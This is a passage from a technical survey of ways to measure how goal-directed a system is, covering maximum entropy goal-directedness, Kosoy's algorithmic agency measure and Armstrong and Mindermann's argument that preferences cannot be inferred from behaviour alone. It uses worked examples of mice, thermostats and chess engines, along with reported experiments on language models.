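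For a single decision, the most random policies all have the form

π(a) = exp(β · U(a)) / Σ exp(β · U(a′)),

where U(a) is the expected utility of action a, the sum runs over all available actions, and β is the "rationality parameter". If β is 0, every action is equally likely. As β grows, the best action becomes more and more likely. For the mouse, the formula gives the cheese side a probability of 0.8 when β = ln 2.

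This policy gives the mouse's choices an average log probability of 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. Uniform guessing gives ln ½ = −0.69. The mouse's MEG is the difference, −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19 nats. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69. In general,

MEG(π) = max E[ Σ ( log π′(action | observations) − log 1/n ) ],

where π′ ranges over the most random policies, the sum runs over the system's decisions, n is the number of options at each one, and the average is over what the real system does.

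In coding terms, MEG is the number of bits saved by a code based on the goal. A thousand of the mouse's choices take 1,000 bits to record in full, and knowing the goal saves about 278 of them. MEG doesn't count the bits needed to state the goal, so it includes the L(D|H) of a two-part code but not the L(H).

MEG improves on raw compressibility. The record of a mouse that always goes left compresses to almost nothing, but the mouse finds the cheese only half the time, so it scores zero for wanting cheese. It would score the full 0.69 if the proposed goal were being on the left.

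### Maximum causal entropy

MEG adapts maximum causal entropy, a method Brian Ziebart developed for inferring goals from behaviour. Ziebart's method starts from a list of features, such as how often the mouse gets cheese and how far it walks, and finds the most random policy that matches the observed average of every feature. "Causal" means that the method measures the randomness of each decision given only what the system could have observed by then. The policy comes with a weight for each feature, and the weighted sum of the features serves as the inferred utility function.

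Ziebart's method can find only utility functions that are weighted sums of the chosen features. MEG replaces the features with a single constraint on expected utility, so the observer can test any utility function.

MEG also doesn't depend on the units of utility. A mouse that values cheese at 2 has the same preferences as one that values it at 1, but with β fixed at 1 the two descriptions give different predictions. For a mouse that always finds the cheese, doubling the utility would improve the average log probability from −0.13 to −0.018. For the 80 percent mouse, it would lower the average from −0.53 to −0.82, which is worse than guessing. Under MEG, doubling the utility halves the best β, so the 80 percent mouse's score stays at 0.19.

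Unlike Orseau and colleagues' model, the exponential formula also assigns a higher probability to small mistakes than to large ones. If three chess moves give winning chances of 60, 58 and 5 percent and β is 20, the second move is about 40,000 times as likely as the third.

### What the score can and cannot be

MEG is never negative, because uniform guessing is one of the candidate policies. Its maximum is the sum of ln n over all decisions, where n is the number of actions available at each decision. A system reaches this maximum if each decision has a single best action and the system always takes it. If a system's decisions cannot affect the utility, every policy has the same expected utility and the most random of them is uniform, so the score is zero. For example, a mouse scores zero for a utility that depends only on the weather.

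A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69 for the goal of getting it, because β can be negative. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* justifies this by treating the score as a measure of how unlikely the mouse's result is to be an accident. By the same logic, a chess engine that skilfully loses every game scores as high for the goal of winning as a champion does. The paper also mentions the option of making the score negative whenever the system does worse than random.

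If the observer doesn't know the goal, MEG takes the highest score over a set of utility functions. For example, the observer might suspect that a video recommender is influencing its users' preferences but not know in which direction. The observer then only needs to name the variables that the goal might concern and try every utility function of them. For a system that follows instructions, the variables must include the instruction. Otherwise a robot that fetches whatever it is told to would seem to have no stable goal.

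Suppose a system's decisions affect next week only through the state of things tomorrow. The paper proves that the system must then score at least as high for some goal about tomorrow as for any goal about next week. This makes goals easier to detect, because looking only a short way ahead can be enough. But a high score doesn't show whether the system pursues tomorrow's state for its own sake or as a means to something later.

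### Computing the score over many steps

When a system makes a series of decisions, the value of each action depends on what the system will do afterwards. Soft value iteration works this out backwards from the last step. At the last step, the value Q of an action is just its expected utility. At each earlier step t,

Qₜ(a) = E[ Uₜ + (1/β) · ln Σ exp(β · Qₜ₊₁(a′)) ].

The logarithm is a softened maximum. It approaches the value of the best next action as β grows, and for smaller positive β it accounts for the system sometimes choosing worse actions. Replacing U with these Q values in the exponential formula gives the most random policy for that β.

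The algorithm starts with some β, computes the policy and compares its expected utility with that of the real system. It raises β a little if the real system does better, lowers it if the real system does worse, and then repeats the process. The quality of the prediction has only one peak as β varies, so these steps lead to the best value. For a perfect system the best β is infinite, and the score approaches its limit without reaching it.

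When the goal is unknown, a neural network represents the utility function, and the algorithm adjusts the network's parameters along with β. This search can get stuck at a local maximum, so the score it finds is only a lower bound on the true score.

### Two experiments beside a cliff

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* tests the algorithms in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. The agent starts at the top left and has to reach the top right without stepping on the cliff between them. At each step, wind pushes it an extra square upwards with probability 0.3. The goal square gives a reward of 10, cliff squares give −10, and all others give −1.

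One experiment made an agent act at random with probability ε and otherwise take the best action.

| ε | Score for the real reward (nats) | Highest score found for any reward (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.091 |

Both scores fall towards zero as the behaviour becomes more random, as they should, but the score for the real reward starts surprisingly low. An optimal agent with a one-square goal scored 37.8 in the other experiment, so acting at random one time in ten seems to reduce the score by about 94 percent. A predictor that gave the best action a 90 percent chance would keep around 70 percent of the score. The exponential formula is probably the cause, because it treats serious mistakes as very unlikely, whereas this agent is as likely to step off the cliff as to make a harmless error. A formula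 that suits a chess player's mistakes can therefore badly underrate a system whose mistakes don't depend on their consequences.

In the other experiment, the agent was always optimal but the goal grew from one square to four.

| Squares in the goal | Score for the real reward | Highest score found for any reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

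More policies do well when the goal is larger, so success is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming at it. The score for the real reward falls by about half, though it rises slightly between three squares and four. The score for an unknown reward stays high because the agent always heads for the nearest goal squares, and a reward for those squares alone predicts its route better. MEG thus gives a higher score to a narrower goal than the one the agent was optimising. In the first row, the search should have found a reward that scores at least as high as the real one, but its average score is lower, which shows how far the search can fall short.

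### A stone, a thermostat and a chess engine

MEG can be worked out by hand for simple versions of the recurring cases.

| System | Options | Goal | Score per decision (nats) | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling stone, direction not a choice | none | be lower | 0 | 0 |
| Falling stone, direction a choice | 4 | be lower | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| Brownian particle | 2 | any | 0 | 0.69 |
| Faultless thermostat | 2 | stay near the setting | 0.69 | 0.69 |
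| Robot that turns right, at a wall | 4 | avoid bumps | 0.29 | 1.39 |
| Chess engine, 10 of 30 moves win | 30 | win | 1.10 | 3.40 |

The stone's score depends entirely on the observer. If the observer treats the stone's direction of movement as a choice between up, down, left and right, the goal of being lower predicts every step and the stone gets the maximum score. The rule about causal influence doesn't exclude the stone, because its direction does affect its height. The observer can exclude the stone only by deciding beforehand that stones don't make choices.

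The thermostat also gets the maximum score, since the best action is always clear and the thermostat always takes it. MEG does not compare the goal with a rival mechanistic explanation, which is what made the thermostat a borderline case for Orseau and colleagues, so it gives no reason to doubt that a thermostat is fully goal-directed.

The robot scores badly because avoiding a bump rules out only one of four moves, so the goal cannot predict that the robot will turn right instead of left. The chess engine also loses points when several moves win equally well. Total scores are misleading too. A thermostat that checks the temperature every minute scores nearly 1,000 nats a day, while a chess engine can score at most about 136 in a game of 40 moves with 30 options each.

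The Brownian particle scores zero, as it should, until gravity acts on it. A grain of dust that hops down 60 percent of the time and up 40 percent scores 0.02 nats per hop for the goal of being lower, or 20 nats in a thousand hops. MEG does not distinguish a particle in a weak field from a weakly rational agent, because the exponential formula comes from statistical physics, where it describes how particles are distributed among states of different energy and β corresponds to the inverse of the temperature.

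### Choices that the observer has to make

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* lists several limitations, the most important being that the score depends on the choice of variables. If a goal can refer to the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, much as in McGregor and colleagues' theorem. The paper therefore says there is little point in measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes.

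To fix this, the paper defines goals over states of the world and leaves out actions. This works fairly well for the robot that endlessly circles four squares. A reward for being on those squares is the same whether the robot moves clockwise or anticlockwise, so the robot gets only about half the maximum score. But if the observer omits the variable that a system's goal depends on, the score may be misleadingly low.

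Scores also depend on the situations a system meets. Two robots might follow the same rule everywhere except on the first square, where one turns left and the other right. If the left turn leads to a maze and the right turn to an empty room, their scores can differ by any amount. A goal that predicts a robot's actions well in the maze may also fail elsewhere, because it happened to match the robot's real goal only in the maze.

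Besides a record of behaviour, the observer needs a way to run other policies in the same environment and see where they lead, in order to calculate what a goal predicts. Running them is easy in a grid but may be computationally intractable in a large environment.

### Wanting cheese where there is none

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* uses variations on the mouse example to argue that these choices leave no objective fact for MEG to measure.

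In one of them, the grid contains no cheese. Every route is then equally good for getting cheese, so MEG gives every route a score of zero, whether the mouse is searching or wandering at random. The paper replies that zero is also the highest score available there, so all behaviour is equally directed at the cheese. This reply is weak if the score measures evidence, since a grid without cheese provides none. A harder case for MEG would be a hungry mouse that methodically checks every corner because it expects to find cheese. Dennett would predict its route from what it believes, but MEG would still give it zero because the score is calculated from the real grid.

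The paper acknowledges that a stone that wants cheese but cannot move also scores zero. So does a mouse that ends up in a black hole whichever way it goes. Every policy then has the same expected utility, so the most random one is uniform and MEG is zero. The paper is less definite about the mouse, and suggests that the result depends on whether one models the two directions as leading to different states with the same utility, but the number of states makes no difference.

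Granularity, already seen in the tennis example, is a more serious problem. A mouse that runs to the cheese might want this piece, any piece, only the protein in it, or an end to its hunger. An observer can distinguish some of these goals by changing the environment, such as by swapping the cheese for a different kind. But each test needs a list of candidate goals, and the observer can always add detail to any goal on the list. In CliffWorld, for example, the narrow goal of reaching the nearest squares outscored the real one.

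In the last variation, two mice choose their directions at the same time, each watching the other. Each decision influences the other, so the diagram of causes contains a loop and the usual calculation no longer works. If the first mouse walks away from the cheese, the second has to work out whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and that depends on what the first expects the second to think. Methods from game theory can handle this, but the computation they need grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

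One can often avoid the loop by treating the other mouse as part of the environment, with a fixed policy. This works well for a chess engine's opponent, because players take turns. But the resulting score holds only for that opponent, since a bluff that works against a cautious mouse may look like a mistake against a bold one.

These cases show that MEG depends on the choice of options, variables and environment. But two observers who make the same choices will calculate the same score, whereas Orseau and colleagues' method does not guarantee that much agreement between observers who use different reference machines.

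The same paper argues that looking inside a system probably wouldn't settle the matter. It reports training up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two tasks, then training a classifier to identify each network's task from its weights. The classifier did no better than chance. The paper concludes that networks don't encode goals directly, but acknowledges that the choice of classifier may explain the result.

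### Averaging over goals

MEG can give every deterministic policy a perfect score because it picks the best goal from a set without charging for the choice. Xu and Rivera average over goals instead. Written as a formula, their comparison with random policies gives a policy π the score

G(π) = P(π | optimal for a random reward) / P(π | random policy).

With ten states and four actions, there are 4¹⁰ (about a million) deterministic policies, each equally likely in a random draw. G averages exactly 1 over all these policies, so some can score above 1 only if others score below it. A policy that is optimal for just one peculiar reward gets a low score.

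Xu and Rivera calculate G from their classifier's output, because computing it directly would require going through every reward function. They trained the classifier on equal numbers of optimal and random policies, so by Bayes's rule G equals p/(1 − p), where p is the probability the classifier gives that a policy was optimal for some reward. A policy with p = 0.9 therefore has a G of 9.

They also try a version that favours simple goals. They sample rewards for only a few states or transitions, leave the rest at or near zero, and compare the resulting policies with those for rewards that cover every state or transition. A sparse reward has a shorter description, and an agent may have to plan further ahead to collect it.

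Xu and Rivera also tested the method in a larger setting, Taxi, a game in which a taxi picks up a passenger and drives to a destination. They trained 50 policies on sparse rewards and 50 on dense ones, and the classifiers learned to tell the two groups apart. But the classifiers failed a check on what they had learned, because their ratings hardly changed when Xu and Rivera altered 70 to 80 actions in each policy so that the taxi got stuck in loops. Xu and Rivera suspect that the classifiers were measuring how often the taxi stays where it is.

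They ran a similar experiment on the language model LLaMA-2-7B. They fine-tuned copies of it on maths problems, giving feedback on one, ten or all of the word fragments in each text. A classifier that read the models' internal activations could usually rank the copies correctly, even on a second set of problems. Sparse training therefore leaves a detectable trace, but the link between sparse training and having a goal is an assumption. A classifier will use any difference between two groups of systems, even one unrelated to goals.

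### Ability and effort

The 80 percent mouse may have a perfect sense of smell and only a mild interest in cheese, or it may be doing its best with a poor nose. MEG gives it 0.19 in both cases. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by defining goal-directedness as the propensity to use one's resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. Their measure is

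GD = (actual result − random result) / (best result within the system's abilities − random result).

With the same utilities as before, a random mouse averages 0 and the mouse averages 0.6. If its nose is right only 80 percent of the time, 0.6 is the best it can do, so GD is 1. If its nose is perfect, it could have averaged 1, so GD is 0.6. A mouse with a perfect nose that always avoids the cheese has a GD of −1, so this measure also distinguishes pursuit from avoidance.

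*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* suggests that accounting for ability could deal with the stone and the black hole. The formula doesn't fully do this, because the best result in those cases is the same as the random one, which makes GD zero divided by zero.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight language models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. The models worked with three, four or five imaginary blocks between 5 and 10 centimetres high. In one task, they had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. They could measure each block as often as they liked, but each measurement had a random error with a standard deviation of 10 percent of the block's height.

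To measure a model's ability, Everitt and colleagues gave it a separate task of estimating the height of a single block, and recorded its errors. They then ran 10,000 simulations of a builder that makes errors of that size and always picks the two blocks it estimates to be tallest. With four blocks, two picked at random have an average combined height of 15 centimetres, and the tallest two average 17. If the simulated builder averaged 16.8 and the model 16.2, the model's GD would be (16.2 − 15)/(16.8 − 15), or 0.67.

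In other tasks, the model had to build two towers of nearly equal height. In one of these, a fifth of its actions went wrong at random and irrelevant passages from Wikipedia interrupted it. Each model did every task and subtask 30 times for each number of blocks.

No model was fully goal-directed on the tasks that involved measuring. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure several times, and built a poor tower anyway.

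A model can take fewer measurements without slacking, since a block that is clearly short needs only one. In another run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured two short blocks once each and two tall ones four times each, and built the best tower. The towers themselves are better evidence, and most models built worse ones than their measuring ability allowed. Longer conversations don't seem to explain the gap. Gemini models generally did better when Everitt and colleagues led them through the same steps one at a time in a single conversation than when left to organise the work themselves.

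The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that GD reflects something stable about them. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped only a little. But Everitt and colleagues measure only pursuit of the goal given in the prompt, so a low score need not mean that a model pursues goals weakly in general. Developers may have trained the models to keep answers short and finish quickly, and a model that stops measuring early could be pursuing that goal very well.

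The method also depends on dividing a task into parts that the observer can test separately. That is possible with blocks, but it is hard to see what a thermostat could do in a subtask that it doesn't already do.

### Errors or false beliefs

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked the language model GPT-OSS-20B to reach a goal square, one move at a time, on grids from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 with varying numbers of walls. The model saw the whole grid as text. Its moves matched the best route less often on larger and more crowded grids, but rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference.

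They then added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door, the model still picked up the useless key in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. When a grid had two equally short routes with a useless key on one of them, the model picked up the key 67.3 percent of the time.

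MEG for reaching the goal square doesn't reflect that last preference, because both routes are optimal, but MEG for getting the key does. If we treat the route as a single choice, the preference scores about 0.06 nats, a third of the 80 percent mouse's score. The model might have acquired a slight goal of collecting keys, or it might have misjudged whether it needed one, and we can't tell which from its moves alone.

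Arghal and colleagues therefore also trained classifiers to decode the model's position, the goal's location and the model's next few moves from its internal activations. They recovered a rough map of the grid, and the model's actions were broadly consistent with it. Unlike MEG, this method estimates how the system represents its surroundings, which matters because a move that is a mistake on the real grid may be the best one on the model's internal map.

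## Weighing the simplicity of a goal against that of a policy

Any behaviour perfectly maximises a utility function that gives 1 to that behaviour and 0 to anything else. MEG excludes such goals by not letting the utility function refer to the system's actions. Another remedy is to penalise long goals. The goal "do exactly this" contains a copy of the behaviour, so it is about as long as the policy it explains, whereas "win at chess" is far shorter than the weights of an engine that wins.

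Orseau and colleagues also prefer short goals, but they use length only to set the starting odds. Vanessa Kosoy, who is working on a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents, uses the difference between the goal's length and the policy's length as the score.

### Kosoy's definition

Let π be the system's policy. Kosoy says that π has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if there are a prior ζ and a utility function U such that every policy π′ with at least as much expected utility as π satisfies

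C(π′) ≥ D_KL(ζ₀ || ζ) + C(U) + g.

C measures complexity in bits, and for now we can treat it as the length of the shortest program. The prior ζ gives the probability of each observation after each history, and represents what the system supposedly believes. A policy's expected utility is the utility it would achieve on average if those beliefs were true. A mouse that searches an empty grid because it expects cheese can therefore count as pursuing cheese, whereas MEG gives it a score of zero.

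The term D_KL(ζ₀ || ζ) is a charge for attributing unusual beliefs. It compares ζ with a reference prior ζ₀, such as Solomonoff's mixture, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This is the average number of extra bits it takes to record events drawn from ζ₀ with a code designed for ζ:

D_KL(ζ₀ || ζ) = Σ ζ₀(x) · log₂(ζ₀(x)/ζ(x)).

If ζ₀ gives each of two possible worlds a probability of one half, and ζ gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the penalty is 0.74 bits. If ζ rules out a world that ζ₀ allows, the penalty is infinite. An observer therefore can't explain a system's behaviour by saying the system is certain that doing anything else would end in disaster.

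To calculate the score, the observer picks a goal and some beliefs, finds the length in bits of the simplest policy that does at least as well as the system, and subtracts the bits needed to describe the goal and beliefs. The score is the largest such difference over all choices of goal and beliefs. The system doesn't have to be optimal. This is an advantage, because a definition that required optimal play would exclude AlphaGo, which lost to its successor AlphaZero.

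The trivial goal of acting exactly as the policy π does is no simpler than π itself. Only π fully achieves this goal, so the simplest policy that does as well takes C(π) bits to describe, and stating the goal also takes about C(π) bits.

No policy of finite complexity does as well as a perfect agent, so the inequality holds for every g and the agent's score is infinite. If C is program length, such an agent cannot be a computer program. The standard example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's ideal agent, which predicts its observations with Solomonoff's mixture and always takes the action with the highest expected reward. A flawless chess player is not perfect in this sense, because a finite program can play flawless chess.

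A policy that tosses a coin at every step scores near zero because g can never exceed C(π), and "toss a coin" takes only a few bits to state. This limit holds because every policy does at least as well as itself. It also means that g is at most a few dozen bits for the falling stone, the circling robot and the robot that turns at walls, since each of their rules can be stated in that many bits.

A robot that works through a fixed list of 1,000 random moves is harder to rule out as an agent, because its policy takes about 2,000 bits to describe. But a goal that only this list achieves has to contain the list. If the goal is short, such as reaching a charger, a much shorter policy will almost always do at least as well. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Kosoy conjectures, but does not prove, that randomly generated policies almost never score highly.

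### Beliefs that contain the policy

Taken literally, the definition has a gap. Suppose the observer attributes to the robot with the random list a prior that puts 75 percent on a world that will punish it forever if it departs from the list, and spreads the other 25 percent according to the reference prior ζ₀. Every event then has at least a quarter of the probability that ζ₀ gives it, so the divergence is at most log₂ 4, or 2 bits, however complicated the punishing world is.

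If the robot cares enough about the distant future, departing from the list risks about three quarters of the available utility and can gain at most one quarter. Only policies that contain the list do as well, and they take about 2,000 bits to describe, while the goal of avoiding punishment takes a few dozen. The robot's score is therefore close to 2,000 bits, even though its moves are random.

Kosoy's 2023 version, the Algorithmic Descriptive Agency Measure, fixes this problem. It requires the beliefs to be the Solomonoff mixture of some universal computer M, and it counts the length of the shortest joint description of U and M against the score. A computer with the punishing world built into it must contain the list, so attributing these beliefs adds about 2,000 bits to the description, and the robot's score falls back to about zero.

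Kosoy interprets the score as roughly the number of bits in a policy's description that contribute to its agency. Changing the reference machine changes the score by at most a constant. The measure of intelligence that Hutter developed with Shane Legg, which averages a system's reward over all computable environments, depends much more on the choice of machine. On some machines, the ideal agent always takes the same action because it expects any other action to lead to permanently minimal reward.

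### A thermostat and a chess engine

Suppose, as before, that the thermostat's rule and its goal each take 20 bits. The simplest policy that keeps the temperature near the setting is the thermostat's own rule, so g is 20 − 20 = 0. No other goal can raise the score above 20 bits, and the constant in the invariance theorem can easily be larger than that. The thermostat's exact score therefore means little, but it is certain to be low, whereas its MEG score was the maximum.

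Suppose the rules of chess and the goal of winning take 5,000 bits to describe, and the chess engine's weights take eight million. If nothing simpler played as well, the engine would score about 7,995,000 bits. But a program that searches every continuation plays perfectly, and it needs only the 5,000 bits for the rules and the goal plus perhaps 1,000 for the search. The engine's score is therefore 1,000 bits at most, and nearly all the information in its weights adds nothing to it.

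A reader of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* raised a general version of this problem. Some approximations to AIXI improve with more computing time, and a fast-growing function such as Ackermann's can specify an enormous amount of time in very few bits. A program that runs such an approximation for that long pursues its goal almost perfectly, but it is barely longer than the goal and the search routine together, so it gets a low score. Kosoy agrees, calls the version based on program length a toy model, and says that a realistic one must count computation.

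A short program cannot always find the best policy by search. A machine with 1,000 internal states, two possible observations and four actions takes about 24,000 bits to write down, so its score cannot exceed that. Another reader proposed a short program that would try every machine of this size and copy the best. Kosoy replied that judging which machine is best requires the Solomonoff prior, which no program can compute. Nobody knows whether any such machine scores close to its limit.

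To penalize computation, Kosoy represents a policy as an automaton with a finite set of states S. At each step, the automaton reads an observation and draws an action and its next state from a probability distribution. A Boolean circuit R carries out this step, and a program P outputs the circuit when run on a fixed universal machine. Kosoy applies five penalties to this representation.

| Cost | How Kosoy measures it |
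|---|---|
| Description | Length of P |
| Computation time | Size of R |
| Computation space | The depth of R or log \|S\|, whichever is larger |
| Precomputation time | Time P takes to run |
| Precomputation space | Memory P needs |

C is a weighted sum of these five, using the logarithms of the two times. Description has a weight of 1, and the other four weights set how much each resource counts relative to description. For a machine-learning system, precomputation corresponds to training and computation to running the trained system. C(U) works in the same way, with circuits that track the history and assign the rewards. In this version, ζ₀ gives each environment a weight of 2^−C, so environments that take more resources to compute start out less likely.

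Kosoy takes logarithms so that a brute-force search over n bits counts for about as much as storing n bits. Exhaustive search in chess therefore adds surprisingly few bits. With 30 options at each of 80 half-moves, there are 30⁸⁰, or about 2³⁹³, lines of play. If the circuit has a part for every line, its size adds 393 bits, since each doubling adds one bit. Printing the circuit takes at least as many steps as it has parts, which adds another 393. Leaving aside the terms for space, the exhaustive player comes to 6,786 bits instead of 6,000, and the engine's score rises only from 1,000 to 1,786.

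The penalty for computing time would have to be around 10,000 bits per doubling for exhaustive search to count as much as the engine's weights. Kosoy does not specify the penalties. The engine scores well above the thermostat at any of these penalties, but the size of the gap depends on how heavily the observer weighs computing time.

### From a score to a goal

Kosoy also suggests using the measure to identify a system's goal. The natural candidates are the utility functions that give the highest score. She doesn't expect this to work for a rock, which has no canonical utility function, but hopes that the answer becomes stable as the score rises. She originally conjectured that if a policy is perfect for two utility functions, the functions must agree, up to a change of scale, near any history.

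Readers soon found counterexamples. One noted that, for a program that plays go, lowering the utility of some strange losing position from −1 to −1.01 would not change the winning strategy, so no observer of that strategy could detect the difference. Kosoy accepted that the conjecture was false as stated, since setting utility to zero after any action the system never takes does not affect what it does. She thinks a revised version may still hold. Her practical aim does not require recovering U exactly. She wants to find behaviour that serves the system's goal better than the system's own behaviour does, which can be possible even if several utility functions remain candidates.

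In another proposal, the observer measures intelligence first and then looks for goals. A system counts as intelligent to the extent that it tends to achieve convergent instrumental goals, which help with almost any final goal. Getting energy and materials is an example. By this measure, a machine that is trying to make paperclips isn't unintelligent just because it makes no staples. The observer then compares systems with the same design and the same intelligence. If one produces paperclips and the other staples, the proposal treats this as a difference in their goals.

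The proposal illustrates the second step with a value function V, which says how good it is to be in each state. Leaving out rewards and discounting, the values have to satisfy

V(s) = maxₐ Σ t(s′ | s, a) · V(s′),

where t(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′. Suppose that a robot can go left or right from its starting square and then stays where it is. Its values for "left" and "right" can be anything, but its value for the starting square must equal the larger of the two. The values that can vary freely are the robot's goal, and the rest follow from them. Changing one of the dependent values on its own would make the robot's behaviour wasteful instead of giving it a new goal.

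However, the proposal has no formula for intelligence. One reply suggests counting how many bits of its surroundings a system can control. Another objects that convergent instrumental goals make sense only for systems that act repeatedly, since a system that answers a single question has no use for more energy. Some final goals also conflict with the convergent ones. A system whose goal is to shut down as soon as possible would count as unintelligent however skilfully it did so. A chess engine acquires nothing outside the game, so the observer would have to treat the board as its whole world. Even then, capturing pieces would not help an engine whose goal was to lose. Which goals are convergent depends on the range of final goals the observer has in mind.

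### One policy, many planners

Both approaches assume that a capable system does what is good for its goal. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* and consider a human whose decisions may be systematically biased. They assume the observer knows the human's whole policy π, including what the human would do in situations that never arise, so further observation cannot help.

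The observer tries to split π into a reward function R and a planner p. The reward function gives each action in each state a number between −1 and 1. The planner turns any reward function into a policy, and contains all of the human's rationality and biases. A pair (p, R) fits if p(R) = π.

Every reward function fits with some planner, because a planner can ignore the reward and output π regardless. An observer might hope to escape this by choosing the pair with the shortest description. Armstrong and Mindermann show that three degenerate pairs are always close to the shortest:

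- An indifferent planner, which outputs π whatever the reward, with a reward of 0 for everything.
- A fully rational planner, which takes the action with the highest reward, with a reward of 1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else.
- A planner that takes the action with the lowest reward, with a reward of −1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else.

Armstrong and Mindermann's proof starts from the shortest planner-reward pair that fits the policy π. Running the pair's planner on its reward gives π, so describing π takes only a few more bits than describing the pair. Each degenerate pair can then be built from π with a few more bits, since picking the best action takes only a loop and a comparison. All three degenerate pairs are therefore within a constant of the minimum length. The constant is small only in what they call a "reasonable" language, one that can express these steps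 briefly. They acknowledge that the intended pair could be a single symbol in some other language, with all the other pairs very long.

The same reasoning gives every pair an opposite. If planner p and reward R fit the behaviour, so do the reward −R and a planner that responds to any reward as p would respond to its negative. Negating both adds only a few bits to the description. A chess champion who wants to lose and always picks the worst moves for that aim is therefore almost as simple to describe as one who wants to win and plays well.

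Armstrong and Mindermann use a hand of poker to illustrate how opposite rewards can lead to the same action. Alice holds a full house, and only four tens would beat her. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. She may want money and call because the odds favour her. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and call because she takes his confidence as a sign that he has the four tens. In this hand, the two rewards are exact negatives of each other. People would normally settle which one she has by watching her in other situations, such as one where she knows Bob's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that interpreting those situations already requires assumptions about how people's actions relate to their wishes.

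Guessing someone's reward function wrongly can lead to large losses. A theorem by Everitt and colleagues implies that if any reward function is possible, then whatever an assistant does on someone's behalf, there is a reward function under which it loses at least half as much as the worst possible choice could.

### Is the intended pair longer?

The argument so far leaves open whether the intended pair is the shortest of all. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is not, partly because it carries detailed information about human biases. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, more for chocolate than for wine. A pair that separates bias from preference has to imply the size of this effect on each product. The indifferent planner implies that no decision is a mistake, which takes almost no bits to state.

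They also argue that people's judgements of rationality vary too much for any simple rule to derive them from behaviour. Americans and Indians have explained the same actions in systematically different ways, and people disagree about which choices are rational in standard decision puzzles. Nobody has yet found a simple procedure for inferring preferences from behaviour, though philosophers and economists have long tried.

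One published reply is that the argument would also undermine physics. Physicists split the history of the universe into laws and initial conditions, and this history also has degenerate splits, such as an empty initial state with a law that lists everything that happens. Yet most people think that simplicity is a good guide to the laws. According to the reply, the complexity of the intended pair does not show that the degenerate pairs are simpler, because the human policy is complex too. If the shortest program for the policy works by running a planner on a reward, that program already contains the information about biases, and the degenerate pairs are slightly longer because they have to contain the program.

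Armstrong answers that physicists are trying to predict what happens, which corresponds to finding the policy π. Splitting π into a planner and a reward is a further step, he argues, and even unlimited data and computing power would not determine the split. He accepts that there might be a simple way to get from the policy to the biases, but thinks the failure to find one is evidence that there isn't. The critic objects that physicists also want to know what would have happened under other conditions, and that they need the split to find out.

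The critic seems right that the conjecture lacks support, and a chess engine shows how it could fail. If the engine works by searching for wins, its shortest description may well be a search routine plus the goal. Closeness to the minimum also matters less than the theorem suggests if the observer uses Solomonoff's weights, because a degenerate pair that is 50 bits longer would then be about a quadrillion times less likely.

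Opposite pairs are harder to rule out. If negating both the planner and the reward adds six bits, the intended pair is favoured by only 64 to 1, and more evidence never changes those odds because both pairs predict the same actions. Engineers often write control problems in terms of a quantity to minimise, and in a language built for that purpose, the planner that minimises its reward could easily be the shorter one.

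Others reply that we could use what people say about themselves. Someone who remarks "if I were more rational, I would be exercising instead of watching television" seems to reveal which part of their policy comes from their preferences and which from irrationality. Armstrong answers that a remark is also behaviour, so the observer needs assumptions about the speaker's honesty and self-knowledge before treating it as evidence of a preference.

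### Subtracting the goal instead of adding it

Penalising computing time, as Kosoy does, doesn't fix the search for the shortest pair. Armstrong and Mindermann consider measures that add the running time, or its logarithm, to the length of the programs. The indifferent planner runs as fast as π. The rational planner would be slower if it had to check every available action against π, but a short addition lets it detect this kind of reward and run π directly. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex doesn't help much either, because one degenerate pair can be used in some states and another in the rest.

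Kosoy's score avoids Armstrong and Mindermann's problem for a different reason. They add the lengths of the planner and the reward, and the total is about the same however the policy is divided between the two. Kosoy instead subtracts the length of the goal from the length of the simplest policy that serves it equally well. The table applies both methods to the chess engine, with a penalty of one bit for each doubling of running time, and ignores small constants.

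| Account of the engine | Reward (bits) | Planner (bits) | Sum (bits) | Kosoy's score for this goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to win and chooses well | 5,000 | 7,995,000 | 8,000,000 | 1,786 |
| Wants nothing and follows its program | 0 | 8,000,000 | 8,000,000 | 0 |
| Wants to follow its program and is fully rational | 8,000,000 | 0 | 8,000,000 | 0 |
| Wants to depart from its program and always does what it wants least | 8,000,000 | 0 | 8,000,000 | −8,000,000 |
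| Wants to lose and chooses as badly as possible | 5,000 | 7,995,000 | 8,000,000 | −5,000 |

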